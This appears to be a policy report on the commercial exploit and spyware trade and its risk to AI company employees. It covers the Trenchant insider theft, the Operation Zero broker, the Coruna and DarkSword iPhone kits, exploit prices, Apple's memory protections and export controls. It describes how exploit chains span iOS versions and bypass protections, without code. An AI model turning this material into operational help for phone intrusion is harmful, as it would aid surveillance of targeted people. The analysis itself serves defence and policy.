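Phishing can give access to a mailbox, but a government that wants everything on a phone usually needs exploits. Some exploits on the market were first made by a Western company for Western intelligence services. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a manager at one such company, admitted selling its exploits to a Russian broker. In March 2026 Google described an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna, which had passed from a spyware vendor's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to criminals operating from China. Some evidence suggests that Coruna also came from Williams's employer, but nobody has proved it.

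### The theft at Trenchant

Trenchant is a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, which formed it from two Australian firms bought in 2018. It sells exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and close allies. Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency (NSA), before joining the business that became Trenchant.

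In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and offered an exploit to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that it is unclear whether the broker ever learned who he was.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied files from it onto a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent them to the broker. An air gap keeps outsiders away but does little to stop a senior employee with full access, so an AI developer that moved its research secrets onto an isolated network would still have this problem.

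Williams sold eight items in about three years. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* calls them "cyber-exploit components", while the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls them zero-day exploits. The difference matters to a buyer because a component may be only one link in an exploit chain.

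In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling part of a Trenchant product. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the internal investigation. Trenchant later fired another employee, who heard from a colleague that the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. He denies leaking them. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

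Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He sold at least one more tool after that. He signed his last known contract in June 2025, when he already knew the FBI was investigating the theft. FBI agents confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed.

On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for nine years. The Department of Justice says he admitted costing his employer $35 million, but Zetter traces that figure to an estimate Williams gave in an FBI interview, which covered only two of the tools. Trenchant's evidence about the damage is sealed. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of the $1.3 million in restitution he already owed. CyberScoop notes that neither company is accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case.

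### Operation Zero and its Dubai company

The United States sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury's announcement, which digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, says the broker sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". It doesn't identify this user, who could be a government, another broker or a criminal group, so there is no public proof that a mid-tier state obtained Trenchant's tools.

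Operation Zero was looking for such customers. According to the Treasury, the company advertised that it sold only to buyers from countries outside NATO, and it tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies. Zelenyuk also controls Special Technology Services, which OFAC (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office, lists as established in Dubai in December 2024. The Department of State says he expected this second company to do business with countries in Asia and the Middle East, and believes he set it up partly to get around American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. A government in the region could have paid the Dubai company without obviously dealing with Russia.

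The sanctions also cover a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the UAE and Uzbekistan. Its founder, Azizjon Mamashoyev, had worked with Operation Zero, as had Oleg Kucherov, a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime gang. A government that buys from such a broker may share a supplier with criminals.

The Treasury also says that Operation Zero tried to develop its own spyware and ways to extract the personal and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications. This is the broker's only publicly known interest in AI companies, and it concerns user data rather than research or model weights.

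Like those on Intellexa, these sanctions don't stop a foreign government from buying. Foreign banks that handle the brokers' money risk sanctions too, but Operation Zero had already avoided banks by paying Williams in cryptocurrency.

### Coruna's three users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete chains. Together they cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The phone's owner only has to open a web page that contains the kit. Code on the page identifies the iPhone model and software version, then loads the exploits that fit.

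Google first caught parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it in highly targeted attacks. That summer Google found the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sites for industrial equipment. The hackers, a suspected Russian espionage group, attacked only selected iPhone users from one area.

At the end of 2025, the kit appeared on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. These sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. The criminals behind them had added a program to Coruna that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

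On at least one site they installed the debug version, which still contained the names the developers had given each exploit and apparently the kit itself. Google collected all five chains from these sites. A government that shares an exploit with users this careless can lose it, however discreet its own operations are. The UAE ran the same risk with Karma's exploit.

Google could not establish how Coruna passed from one group to the next, but thinks the pattern suggests an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a second case that supports this. Several spyware vendors and suspected state hackers had used DarkSword, a newer iPhone exploit chain, since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The Turkish vendor PARS Defense used it in Turkey, and one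 of its customers used it in Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna also adopted DarkSword.

### Who made Coruna

Google did not name Coruna's maker, but it reported that the exploits came with extensive notes in native English and that two of them used the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a 2023 campaign against iPhones. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that campaign after noticing suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its office Wi-Fi, and Russia's security service blamed the NSA for it.

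Kaspersky's *Coruna* also compares the code and finds that one of the kit's exploits is an updated version of the one in Triangulation, and that four others share its underlying code. The shared code is much stronger evidence than the shared flaws, because details of those flaws had long been public and anyone could have written a new exploit for them. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote this part of both kits, but it doesn't name the author.

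The claim of an American origin comes from other sources. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify and a former NSA employee, said in a presentation that Coruna was "very likely developed by or for the U.S. government", but later in the same talk called an American origin a good bet, "though certainly not a sure bet" (Nextgov, *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*, 2026).

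Two former L3Harris employees gave more specific evidence, telling Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools, and one remembered "Coruna" as the internal name of a component. They spoke anonymously, and L3Harris did not respond to a request for comment. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, writes that this report makes Coruna "definitely of US origin", a stronger claim than either employee made.

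The link to Williams is weaker still. The dates fit, because he sold Trenchant's tools from 2022 to 2025, and a sale by Operation Zero would explain how Russian spies got the kit. But the first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer. Operation Zero could have supplied that company too, or Coruna could have leaked another way, such as through one of Trenchant's lawful customers. The public court records don't identify the eight items Williams stole. Coruna contains 23 exploits, but that doesn't rule him out, since one item could contain several.

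For a mid-tier state, how widely Coruna spread matters more than who built it. A spyware customer and a criminal group both obtained the kit, which Google calls extremely well engineered, and neither would have needed the skill to build it.

### How exploits age

In February 2025 the surveillance company's customer was attacking iPhones through a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. By then the exploit could work only on phones whose owners had not installed the year-old patch.

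After a patch, an exploit works on fewer phones each month, but a seller can combine it with others to cover a wide range of old versions. Coruna contains five browser exploits for successive ranges of iOS versions. The first works up to iOS 15.1.1, the second from 15.2 to 15.5, and the rest extend coverage to 17.2.1.

Old exploits are much more useful to criminals than to a government spying on one person. The criminals could profit from any website visitor who hadn't updated their phone, but a government that wants a particular engineer's messages needs that engineer to have fallen behind on updates. An AI company can largely prevent this by blocking phones with outdated software from work accounts.

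Updating isn't a complete defence. In November 2025, DarkSword could attack phones running iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them by iOS 26.3. Coruna is built to stop if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that disables features attackers often exploit. Google recommends the setting to anyone who can't update.

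Exploits can also be useful after the flaws they target are patched. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have advanced techniques from Coruna that they can modify and use with newly found flaws. A government with a few good engineers could learn from such a kit even if none of its targets still had a vulnerable phone.

### Advertised prices and actual payments

Brokers advertise very large rewards. Advance Security Solutions launched in 2025 offering up to $20 million, according to *Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026). That figure is a maximum, and it also helps a new company attract attention. The contracts in the Williams case are better evidence because they record what a broker agreed to pay for particular tools.

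| Offer or contract | Amount | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Security Solutions' top offer, 2025 | Up to $20 million | None; this is an advertisement |
| Williams's first contract, 2022 | About $240,000 | Contract terms in court records |
| His contract of December 2023 | $2 million | Contract terms in court records |
| His contract of June 2025 | $500,000 | He received the first $300,000 |
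| All his contracts | More than $4 million | He received at least $1.3 million |

The $2 million contract was consistent with a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so the advertisements had some basis in fact. But Williams received only about a third of the total he was promised. The broker typically paid part of the price once it had checked that the code worked, and the rest later if the code kept working. A patch could therefore cost the seller most of the price, which gave him a reason to keep repairing the code. In one case Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

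These are the prices a broker pays. A government buying from the broker would presumably pay more, but Operation Zero's resale prices aren't public. One of the few known prices paid by a government is the roughly $750,000 the UAE spent in 2016 on Karma's exploit and some others. Williams also had unusual reasons to accept a low price, since he hadn't paid to develop the tools and couldn't openly offer them to anyone else. If his estimate of $35 million for two of them was even roughly right, Operation Zero paid far less than they were worth.

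At these prices, a mid-tier state can easily afford individual exploits. Keeping a complete chain working is harder, and NSO's customers pay millions of dollars to avoid doing it themselves.

### Apple's memory protections

Most of the exploits described so far corrupt a phone's memory, as FORCEDENTRY did when it wrote past the end of the space reserved for an image. Apple has responded by fixing individual flaws and by making memory corruption harder to exploit.

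One protection, pointer authentication, adds a cryptographic signature to many of the addresses a program uses to find its code and data. An attacker who overwrites such an address must also produce a valid signature. Another, the Page Protection Layer, guards the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use, even from an attacker who already controls the core of the operating system.

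Ten of the 23 exploits Google lists in Coruna exist only to get around these protections, five for pointer authentication and five for the Page Protection Layer. Without the two protections, Coruna would have needed 13 exploits to cover the same phones. The count doesn't show how long each exploit took to develop, but the developers had to find new bypasses repeatedly as Apple changed its software.

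In September 2025 Apple added a stronger protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17. The phone gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. If an exploit writes past the end of one block into the next, the tags normally differ and the phone shuts the program down. This should make attacks like FORCEDENTRY much harder and more expensive to develop.

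The memory-tagging protection needs new chips, so older iPhones don't get the full protection even with software updates. An AI company could buy new phones for the few hundred employees in its most sensitive roles for far less than the price of one Pegasus licence. The protection also doesn't cover every kind of flaw. In 2023, for example, Intellexa bypassed Apple's check on software signatures using a method that memory tags would not have detected.

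Higher development costs probably make mid-tier states more dependent on vendors, which can spread those costs across many customers. They also encourage vendors to share or resell exploit chains, as several apparently did with DarkSword.

### Whether AI replaces the vendor

AI, by contrast, lowers costs. Models can search software for unknown flaws and help write the code that exploits them. They can also compare a patched program with the previous version to find what the patch fixed, which gives attackers a quicker way into phones that haven't been updated.

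Defenders can use the same abilities, and Apple has the advantage of its own source code. When it fixes a flaw, no broker or vendor can use that flaw on updated phones. But Apple has to find and fix a great many flaws, while an attacker needs only enough for one working chain. Overall, AI probably favours Apple on phones that update quickly and attackers on phones that don't.

Coruna contains one small, possible sign of AI assistance. Some messages in the criminals' theft program include emojis and read as if a language model had written them. This is only Google's impression, and it concerns the program that runs after the break-in, which is the easiest part to write. The exploits target software from 2023 and earlier, so they don't show what the AI models of late 2026 could produce.

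The DarkSword case suggests that cheap AI help might matter first in putting exploits to use. The hackers who targeted Saudi users made basic mistakes in deploying the chain. One version of their code loaded the exploit for iOS 18.7 whatever iOS version the phone was running. PARS Defense had the same chain, but its code chose the right exploit and encrypted it on the way to the phone. An AI coding assistant could probably have found the Saudi group's mistake in minutes. A government with little expertise that bought an exploit could get similar help with adapting it, writing the spyware and setting up servers. In Project Raven, the UAE paid a team of former American intelligence staff to do that work.

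Buying a single exploit would then become a more realistic alternative to a full Pegasus or Predator licence, especially for a state that already has a few engineers. A state could do without sellers altogether only if AI could also find new flaws in the latest iPhones and defeat their memory protections faster than Apple can use AI to remove the flaws. Vendors will have the same models as their customers, along with years of private techniques and exploits, so they may keep their lead even as the work gets cheaper.

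If a state also used a model running on an American company's servers to attack an AI company, the American company could notice the work and block the account, and it might itself be the intended victim. The state could avoid this by downloading a model and running it itself.

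## Suspected spyware on the phones of people at AI companies

An exploit kit such as Coruna can attack the iPhone of anyone who opens a malicious web page, so it could presumably reach an AI company's staff. It is much harder to establish whether anyone has used spyware against them. The closest public case is a set of unusual iPhone crashes that iVerify described in June 2025. iVerify suspects that hacking attempts caused some of the crashes, but Apple disagrees.

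### Crashes on a few iPhones

An iPhone keeps a log when a program crashes. An exploit that corrupts memory can crash the program it attacks, so iVerify collects these logs from its users and looks for unusual patterns. Between April 2024 and January 2025, it gathered crash data from nearly 50,000 phones. According to iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name*, the company's software flagged a rare crash in imagent, the process that handles iMessage traffic.

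These crashes made up 0.0016% of the logs, or about one in 62,500. iVerify's figures conflict. The same report also puts the share below 0.001%, and the accompanying blog post gives 0.0001%.

In that post, iVerify (2025) counts six phones that it believes an attacker targeted. Four had the unusual crashes, and two showed "clear signs of successful exploitation". The technical report, however, expresses only moderate confidence that the attacker got into at least one phone.

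The owners had ties to political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. iVerify has not published how many worked in AI, or for which companies. If the six phones cover all four groups and each owner belonged to only one, at most three were AI employees. The blog post refers to "A.I. companies", but Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* mentions only one, which may not have been a frontier developer.

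### The suspected iMessage flaw

iPhone users can choose a name and picture to appear on their contacts' phones. When they change these details, iMessage can send their contacts a "nickname update". The imagent process kept lists of these updates, and one part of the program could change a list while another part was still reading it. If that happened at the wrong moment, imagent tried to use memory it had already released, and crashed.

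iVerify named the flaw NICKNAME. It thinks an attacker could have triggered the flaw by sending many updates in quick succession, then used the corrupted memory as one step in an exploit chain. The crashes occurred only on iOS versions 17.2.1 to 18.1.1. In iOS 18.3, Apple changed the code so that each part of the program worked from its own fixed copy of the list.

Apple confirmed that the flaw existed, but iVerify did not show that anyone had exploited it. iVerify recovered no exploit, malicious message or spyware, whereas the Citizen Lab had captured the file that carried FORCEDENTRY. iVerify's researchers followed a nickname update through iMessage on test devices but did not report causing the crash on purpose. They managed to send an update only after the two phones had been in contact. A zero-click attack by a stranger would have to avoid this restriction, which the researchers suspect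 is possible.

### One phone's emptied folders

The best evidence of a successful attack comes from one phone, for which iVerify obtained a backup and diagnostic files. Twenty seconds after a crash, something began changing the folders that hold message attachments, and iVerify later found those folders empty. Spyware has left similar traces in confirmed attacks when it deleted evidence of how it got in. About 80 days later, folders of the same kind changed again.

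iVerify acknowledges that the owner could have caused this by deleting many messages at once. It considers the timing suspicious, because the deletions came 20 seconds after a crash "on two occasions", outside business hours. But the timeline in its report lists an imagent crash only before the first round of deletions. iVerify also got the data too late to look for other parts of an exploit chain. It hasn't disclosed whether this phone belonged to someone at an AI company.

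A second phone belonged to a senior EU government official. About 30 days after the phone crashed, Apple warned the official of a spyware attack. Someone probably targeted the official, but the crash may have been unrelated.

### Apple's reply

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, rejected iVerify's conclusion. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* prints his full statement, in which he called the flaw "a conventional software bug," cited data from Apple's own devices, and said iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence.

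Apple presumably has crash data from many more phones than iVerify does, and it knows why it warned the EU official. If its data shows the same crash on ordinary people's phones, iVerify's main argument fails. But Apple has not published the data, and it has a commercial interest in denying that hackers exploited its software, just as iVerify, which sells phone security, has an interest in finding attacks.

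### How much rare crashes can show

iVerify's main argument is that the crashes appeared only on the phones of people whom a sophisticated attacker would want to spy on. The strength of this argument depends on how many such people iVerify was monitoring. If they were a tenth of its users, four crashes striking phones at random would all land on theirs about once in 10,000 tries. If they were half, it would happen once in 16.

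iVerify doesn't give the proportion. It describes the overwhelming majority of its users as consumers and rank-and-file employees, including people at technology companies and government agencies. Some of the affected phones also belonged to people in technology and government, so a lot depends on whom iVerify counted as high-risk. It does add that the affected organisations had all described credible earlier attacks on their members.

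High-risk people may also message more contacts than most users do. A campaign worker or journalist who exchanges messages with hundreds of people will receive more nickname updates, so two are more likely to arrive almost together and cause the crash by accident. iVerify did not report a comparison with ordinary people who use iMessage as heavily.

The crash is also less strange than its small share of the logs makes it seem, largely because imagent hardly ever crashes. All imagent crashes together made up only 0.0042% of the logs, and the nickname flaw accounted for more than a third of those crashes.

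Rare crashes are still a sensible way to choose which phones to examine, though here the examination found one suspicious phone and no spyware. An attack on that phone is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any of the six phones was attacked, let alone an AI employee's.

### Signs pointing to China

iVerify did not identify an attacker, but it thought the circumstantial evidence could point to the Chinese Communist Party. Each victim met at least one of three conditions. Some had already been targets of Chinese hackers, such as Salt Typhoon, a group known for breaking into American telephone companies. Others had business interests that conflicted with the party's or were of particular interest to it, or had campaigned against the party.

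Almost anyone at a leading AI company would meet the second condition. SecurityWeek's report that Chinese state hackers had previously targeted all the victims makes the link sound stronger than iVerify's post does.

If China was responsible, we can learn little from the case about mid-tier states. No public evidence indicates that the attacker bought the exploit. But strong states do sometimes buy exploits, and CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, notes that some states use commercial suppliers to make attacks harder to trace. So even finding a commercial product on one of the phones would not have shown that the attacker was a mid-tier state.

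### An exploit developer and Jeff Bezos

Two cases from elsewhere in the technology industry raise similar problems. In March 2025 Apple warned a former developer at Trenchant, the exploit maker whose tools Peter Williams stole, that someone had targeted his iPhone with mercenary spyware. Trenchant had recently fired the developer and suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He told TechCrunch about the warning that October.

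A forensic expert's first check found no sign of infection, but the developer did not provide the full copy of his phone needed for a deeper analysis. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. A foreign government might have wanted his knowledge of iPhone exploits, and an agency investigating the leak would also have had a motive. He held no public position but, like an AI researcher, was a valuable target because of what he knew.

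The alleged hack of Jeff Bezos's phone through the Saudi crown prince's WhatsApp account would be much more relevant to mid-tier states, if it took place. In May 2018 Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, received a video from the account of the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. FTI Consulting, which examined the phone for Bezos, found that the data leaving it rose nearly 300-fold within hours. It concluded with "medium to high confidence" that the crown prince's account had been used to hack the phone. In January 2020 two United Nations human rights experts called for an investigation and suggested that the attacker had probably used commercial spyware such as Pegasus.

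Saudi Arabia called the accusation absurd, and NSO denied that its technology was involved. FTI found no known spyware on the phone. Security researchers objected that a jump in outgoing data can have innocent causes, and that FTI had failed to decrypt a file that arrived with the video.

Saudi Arabia had a possible motive unrelated to Amazon's technology, since Bezos owned The Washington Post, which published the Saudi critic Jamal Khashoggi. The case may show that a mid-tier state was willing to attack the head of a large American company, but it isn't evidence that the state wanted the company's secrets.

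### No confirmed case at a frontier developer

As of early December 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly confirmed commercial spyware on the phone of any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another frontier AI developer. The known espionage incidents at these companies are of other kinds.

In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the device around 30 September in one of its San Francisco offices. The engineer is a Saudi national, but that doesn't establish that the Saudi government or any other was involved. Spyware on the phone of someone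 in that room could have recorded the same conversations without anyone having to enter the building to install a device.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on how the companies are responding to state espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates its private meeting rooms from its public ones. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and it warned investors that people using false identities keep applying for jobs. The companies might emphasise staff and buildings because that is where they have found attacks, or because that is what they are willing to discuss.

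### What Apple's warnings reveal

Most people targeted with spyware find out only if Apple or another company tells them. Apple shows its warning on the iPhone's lock screen, sends an email and puts a notice on the user's account page. It describes these as high-confidence alerts and has sent them to people in more than 150 countries since 2021. It doesn't explain what triggered a warning, because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection, and it doesn't name the attacker or the attacker's country.

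Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) explains that only a forensic examination can confirm that an attack succeeded. Such examinations have confirmed spyware on the phones of people Apple had warned in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* reports that the Citizen Lab confirmed in 2025 that attackers had used Graphite, spyware from the vendor Paragon, to target journalists whom Apple had warned.

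Other examinations fail to identify the attacker. In late October 2026, Apple began sending spyware warnings to people in 99 countries. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security researcher Costin Raiu had verified several of the warnings but had found no traces that could confirm who was responsible.

An earlier round of warnings, that August, reached 110 countries. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) quotes John Scott-Railton, who believes that for every warning someone makes public there is a "huge notification iceberg" that stays private. Some of those private warnings may well have gone to employees of AI companies. A journalist can gain support by announcing a warning, but an engineer would more likely tell the employer's security team, which has good reasons to keep quiet.

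Apple also misses attacks. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the owners of phones on which iVerify found Coruna or DarkSword had received no warning. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports that some of Apple's warnings went to people with no obvious value to a spy, including a limousine driver in Australia. A target's job is therefore weak evidence of who sent the spyware or why.

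### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

Few people have their phones examined for spyware. The Citizen Lab and Amnesty International, which have confirmed many of the public cases, mainly help journalists, activists and other members of civil society, so their findings are much better evidence about attacks on those groups than about attacks on engineers.

Evidence may also be gone by the time an examiner checks a phone. Some spyware deletes its own traces, as Predator's guard module does, and iVerify lost evidence because weeks or months had passed since the crashes.

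iVerify's 2026 figures give a rough idea of how many infections might go unreported. It found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of company phones. Across all its detections, about a quarter involved mercenary spyware such as Pegasus, and the rest involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. At those rates, one scan of every phone at a company with 5,000 employees would find three or four infections, about one of them mercenary spyware. iVerify's customers may not be typical, and AI companies may protect their phones better than most. But the public almost never hears which companies had infected phones.

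The criminal infections could matter to a government too. Rocky Cole of iVerify told CyberScoop that criminals steal login details to sell on the black market. A mid-tier state could buy the login details of someone at an AI company there without dealing with a spyware vendor.

If one in ten successful attacks on AI employees became public, there would be a 73% chance that three attacks all stayed hidden, but only about a 4% chance that 30 did. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against a large campaign than against a small one. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but a government could spy on a few carefully chosen researchers with a good chance that no case ever became public.

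## How the purchases differ, and which governments can make them

A government that wanted to spy on an AI company could choose among the five kinds of purchase described so far. They differ mainly in how much the buyer has to do itself and how easily someone else could stop it. The prices below are only a rough guide because they come from different years and cover different things.

| | Pegasus (NSO) | Predator (Intellexa) | Project Raven (UAE) | Indian hack-for-hire firms | Resold exploits (Operation Zero, Coruna) |
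|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the client bought | Phone spyware with servers and support; zero-click infection cost extra | Phone spyware, usually delivered by a link | Experienced hackers who built and ran a unit | The contents of mailboxes | Exploits, from single components to full chains |
| Price | About $7 million for 15 phones at a time; up to $10.5 million with zero-click infection and use abroad | €5.6 million in one reported sale | Total unknown; about $750,000 for the first iPhone exploit and some others | A few thousand dollars per mailbox, up to $20,000 | $240,000 to $2 million in three known contracts between the thief and the broker; resale prices unknown |
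| Skill the client needed | Very little | Little, apart from writing a convincing message | Enough to choose targets and manage the staff | None | A team that can complete and run the attack |
| Usual target | Phones | Phones | iPhones, email and cloud accounts | Email accounts | iPhones, in the Coruna case |
| Who could see or stop it | NSO could end the service and may have seen targets; Israel controls export licences | Intellexa's staff could see at least some targets | The hired staff saw the work and could quit; the US could prosecute the Americans | The firm and the middleman | Nobody could withdraw the code, but Apple could patch the flaws |
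| What the client kept after being cut off | Stolen data, but probably no way to infect more phones | Stolen data, but probably no new exploits | Software, stolen data and some skills | Mailboxes already delivered | The code, which worked until a patch |

Buyers who want more control need more skill. NSO does the difficult work for its customers, so it can end their operations. Once a buyer who can do that work alone has an exploit, nobody can take it back. Project Raven was between these two in both skill and control.

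A government can buy a stolen mailbox for little money and without an export authority's approval, but this is also the purchase that an AI company can block most cheaply, by requiring security keys.

Middlemen can raise any of these prices. People in the exploit trade told the Atlantic Council that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price, so a $2 million exploit would cost between $2.7 million and $3 million after three such sales. The reseller MATIC added nearly $1.5 million when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. The Atlantic Council argues that these markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states. That is plausible for poor countries, but an extra million or two would hardly stop a government that can already afford Pegasus.

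### Governments that vendors accept

Israel decides which governments may buy from its spyware vendors and uses that power as a diplomatic tool. According to Chin-Rothmann's *Cyber Mercenaries*, it licensed Pegasus to the UAE and Bahrain, which both established relations with Israel in 2020. NSO ended its sales to Saudi Arabia in 2018 after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but the Israeli defence ministry pressed the company to restore access the next year.

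Israel has blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus since at least 2019, which Chin-Rothmann attributes to Israel's interest in good relations with Russia. Being friendly with the United States is evidently not enough to get a licence.

Many European governments were accepted too. A European Parliament committee found at least 22 Pegasus customers in 14 EU countries.

European countries also export surveillance technology. For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch obtained Bulgarian export records that confirm sales to Azerbaijan and 20 other countries between 2020 and 2023. The buyers included Mexico, Morocco, Serbia, the UAE and Vietnam. Ukraine was also a buyer, so a government that one exporter refuses may still find another.

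The Bulgarian records don't name the companies or products. They cover intrusion software, systems for intercepting phone traffic and other surveillance technology, but most of the 21 countries can't be matched to a specific type. Even in Azerbaijan's case, Human Rights Watch could establish only that the country received intrusion software, interception systems or both in 2022. Security experts separately found substantial evidence that Azerbaijan was a Pegasus customer.

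### Governments that cannot buy openly

Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel but has bought Israeli surveillance technology through intermediaries. According to the Atlantic Council, it used resellers in Hungary and Thailand in 2018. In 2021 it bought from Passitora, a reseller belonging to Intellexa, through a second company that operated from the British Virgin Islands. These are the best-documented purchases by a government that couldn't deal directly with the seller, although the obstacle was Bangladesh's own law.

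Iran and North Korea have a much bigger problem, since neither could expect an export licence from Israel or an EU country. They would have to use brokers, obtain tools second-hand, or rely on the hackers both governments already have.

Neither Iran nor North Korea is among the known customers in the five cases. Operation Zero's rules would have allowed a sale to either, but the US Treasury did not name the user of the stolen Trenchant tools. Both countries may well have wanted the tools, but that does not show that they bought them.

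The suspected Russian group's use of Coruna and DarkSword is better evidence that a government can obtain commercial exploits without being an accepted customer. However, how the group got Coruna is unknown, and Russia has a strong hacking program of its own.

Second-hand tools are usually worse. The Atlantic Council's interviewees said old exploits become easier to detect and less effective as they circulate. The chief executive of Memento Labs, an Italian spyware vendor, said one of its clients had misused outdated versions of its malware. A barred government may pay several markups for an exploit that no longer works on an updated phone. Prompt updates should protect an AI company's staff better against such a buyer than against a Pegasus customer.

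### European export rules

International controls on this trade are weak. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, added intrusion software to their common list. Exporters in those countries now need a licence, but the arrangement isn't legally binding and each of its 42 members decides how to enforce it.

A binding European Union law, rewritten in 2021, requires exporters of listed surveillance technology to get a licence from their national authority. They may also need one for unlisted technology if it could contribute to internal repression or serious human rights violations. The authority must consider the buyer's human rights record before deciding.

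Human Rights Watch argues that a duty to "consider" the record is too weak. In 2023, for instance, Poland licensed the sale of phone interception systems to Rwanda, whose government has reportedly used spyware against thousands of activists, journalists and politicians. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the sale and found no risk of misuse.

Outsiders also struggle to check these decisions. The 2021 law requires an annual public report on surveillance exports. In January 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines for member states to list the types of technology separately from the destinations, so readers usually can't tell which technology went to which country. The Commission says combining the two could reveal confidential information about the few companies in the market. Human Rights Watch replies that the law doesn't require company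 names. It requested the underlying data from all 27 member states, but only seven provided it. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, did not.

Better reporting would do little to protect an AI company, because the law's provisions on surveillance technology mainly address repression. A government with a good human rights record could satisfy those provisions and still use the product to steal research. Licensing authorities must also consider foreign policy and how the buyer intends to use the product, so they could refuse such a sale if they knew its purpose, but the buyer would have no reason to disclose it.

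The Commission was due to begin evaluating the law by September 2026. In the meantime, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) explains how governments can apply their existing rules to intrusion tools.

### The American executive order

In March 2023 President Biden restricted the US government's use of commercial spyware. The order, *Prohibition on Use by the United States Government of Commercial Spyware* (Federal Register, 2023), covers products that pose a significant security risk to the government or that foreign governments are likely to misuse. A vendor whose customers attack Americans could lose the chance to sell to US agencies, but the order doesn't stop other countries from buying spyware.

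The order's main public test involved Paragon, the Israeli-founded company that makes Graphite. In September 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, but suspended it within weeks to check whether the contract complied with the order. According to Poulson, an American private equity firm bought Paragon soon afterwards and merged it into a Virginia company. ICE lifted the suspension around the end of August 2025. Access Now reports that ICE has since told Congress it used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases.

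Michigan Public describes the revival of the contract as temporary. The Trump administration does not appear to have revoked the order.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for the whole market, including exploit brokers and hackers-for-hire. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes itself as "voluntary and non-binding", and 27 countries have signed it.

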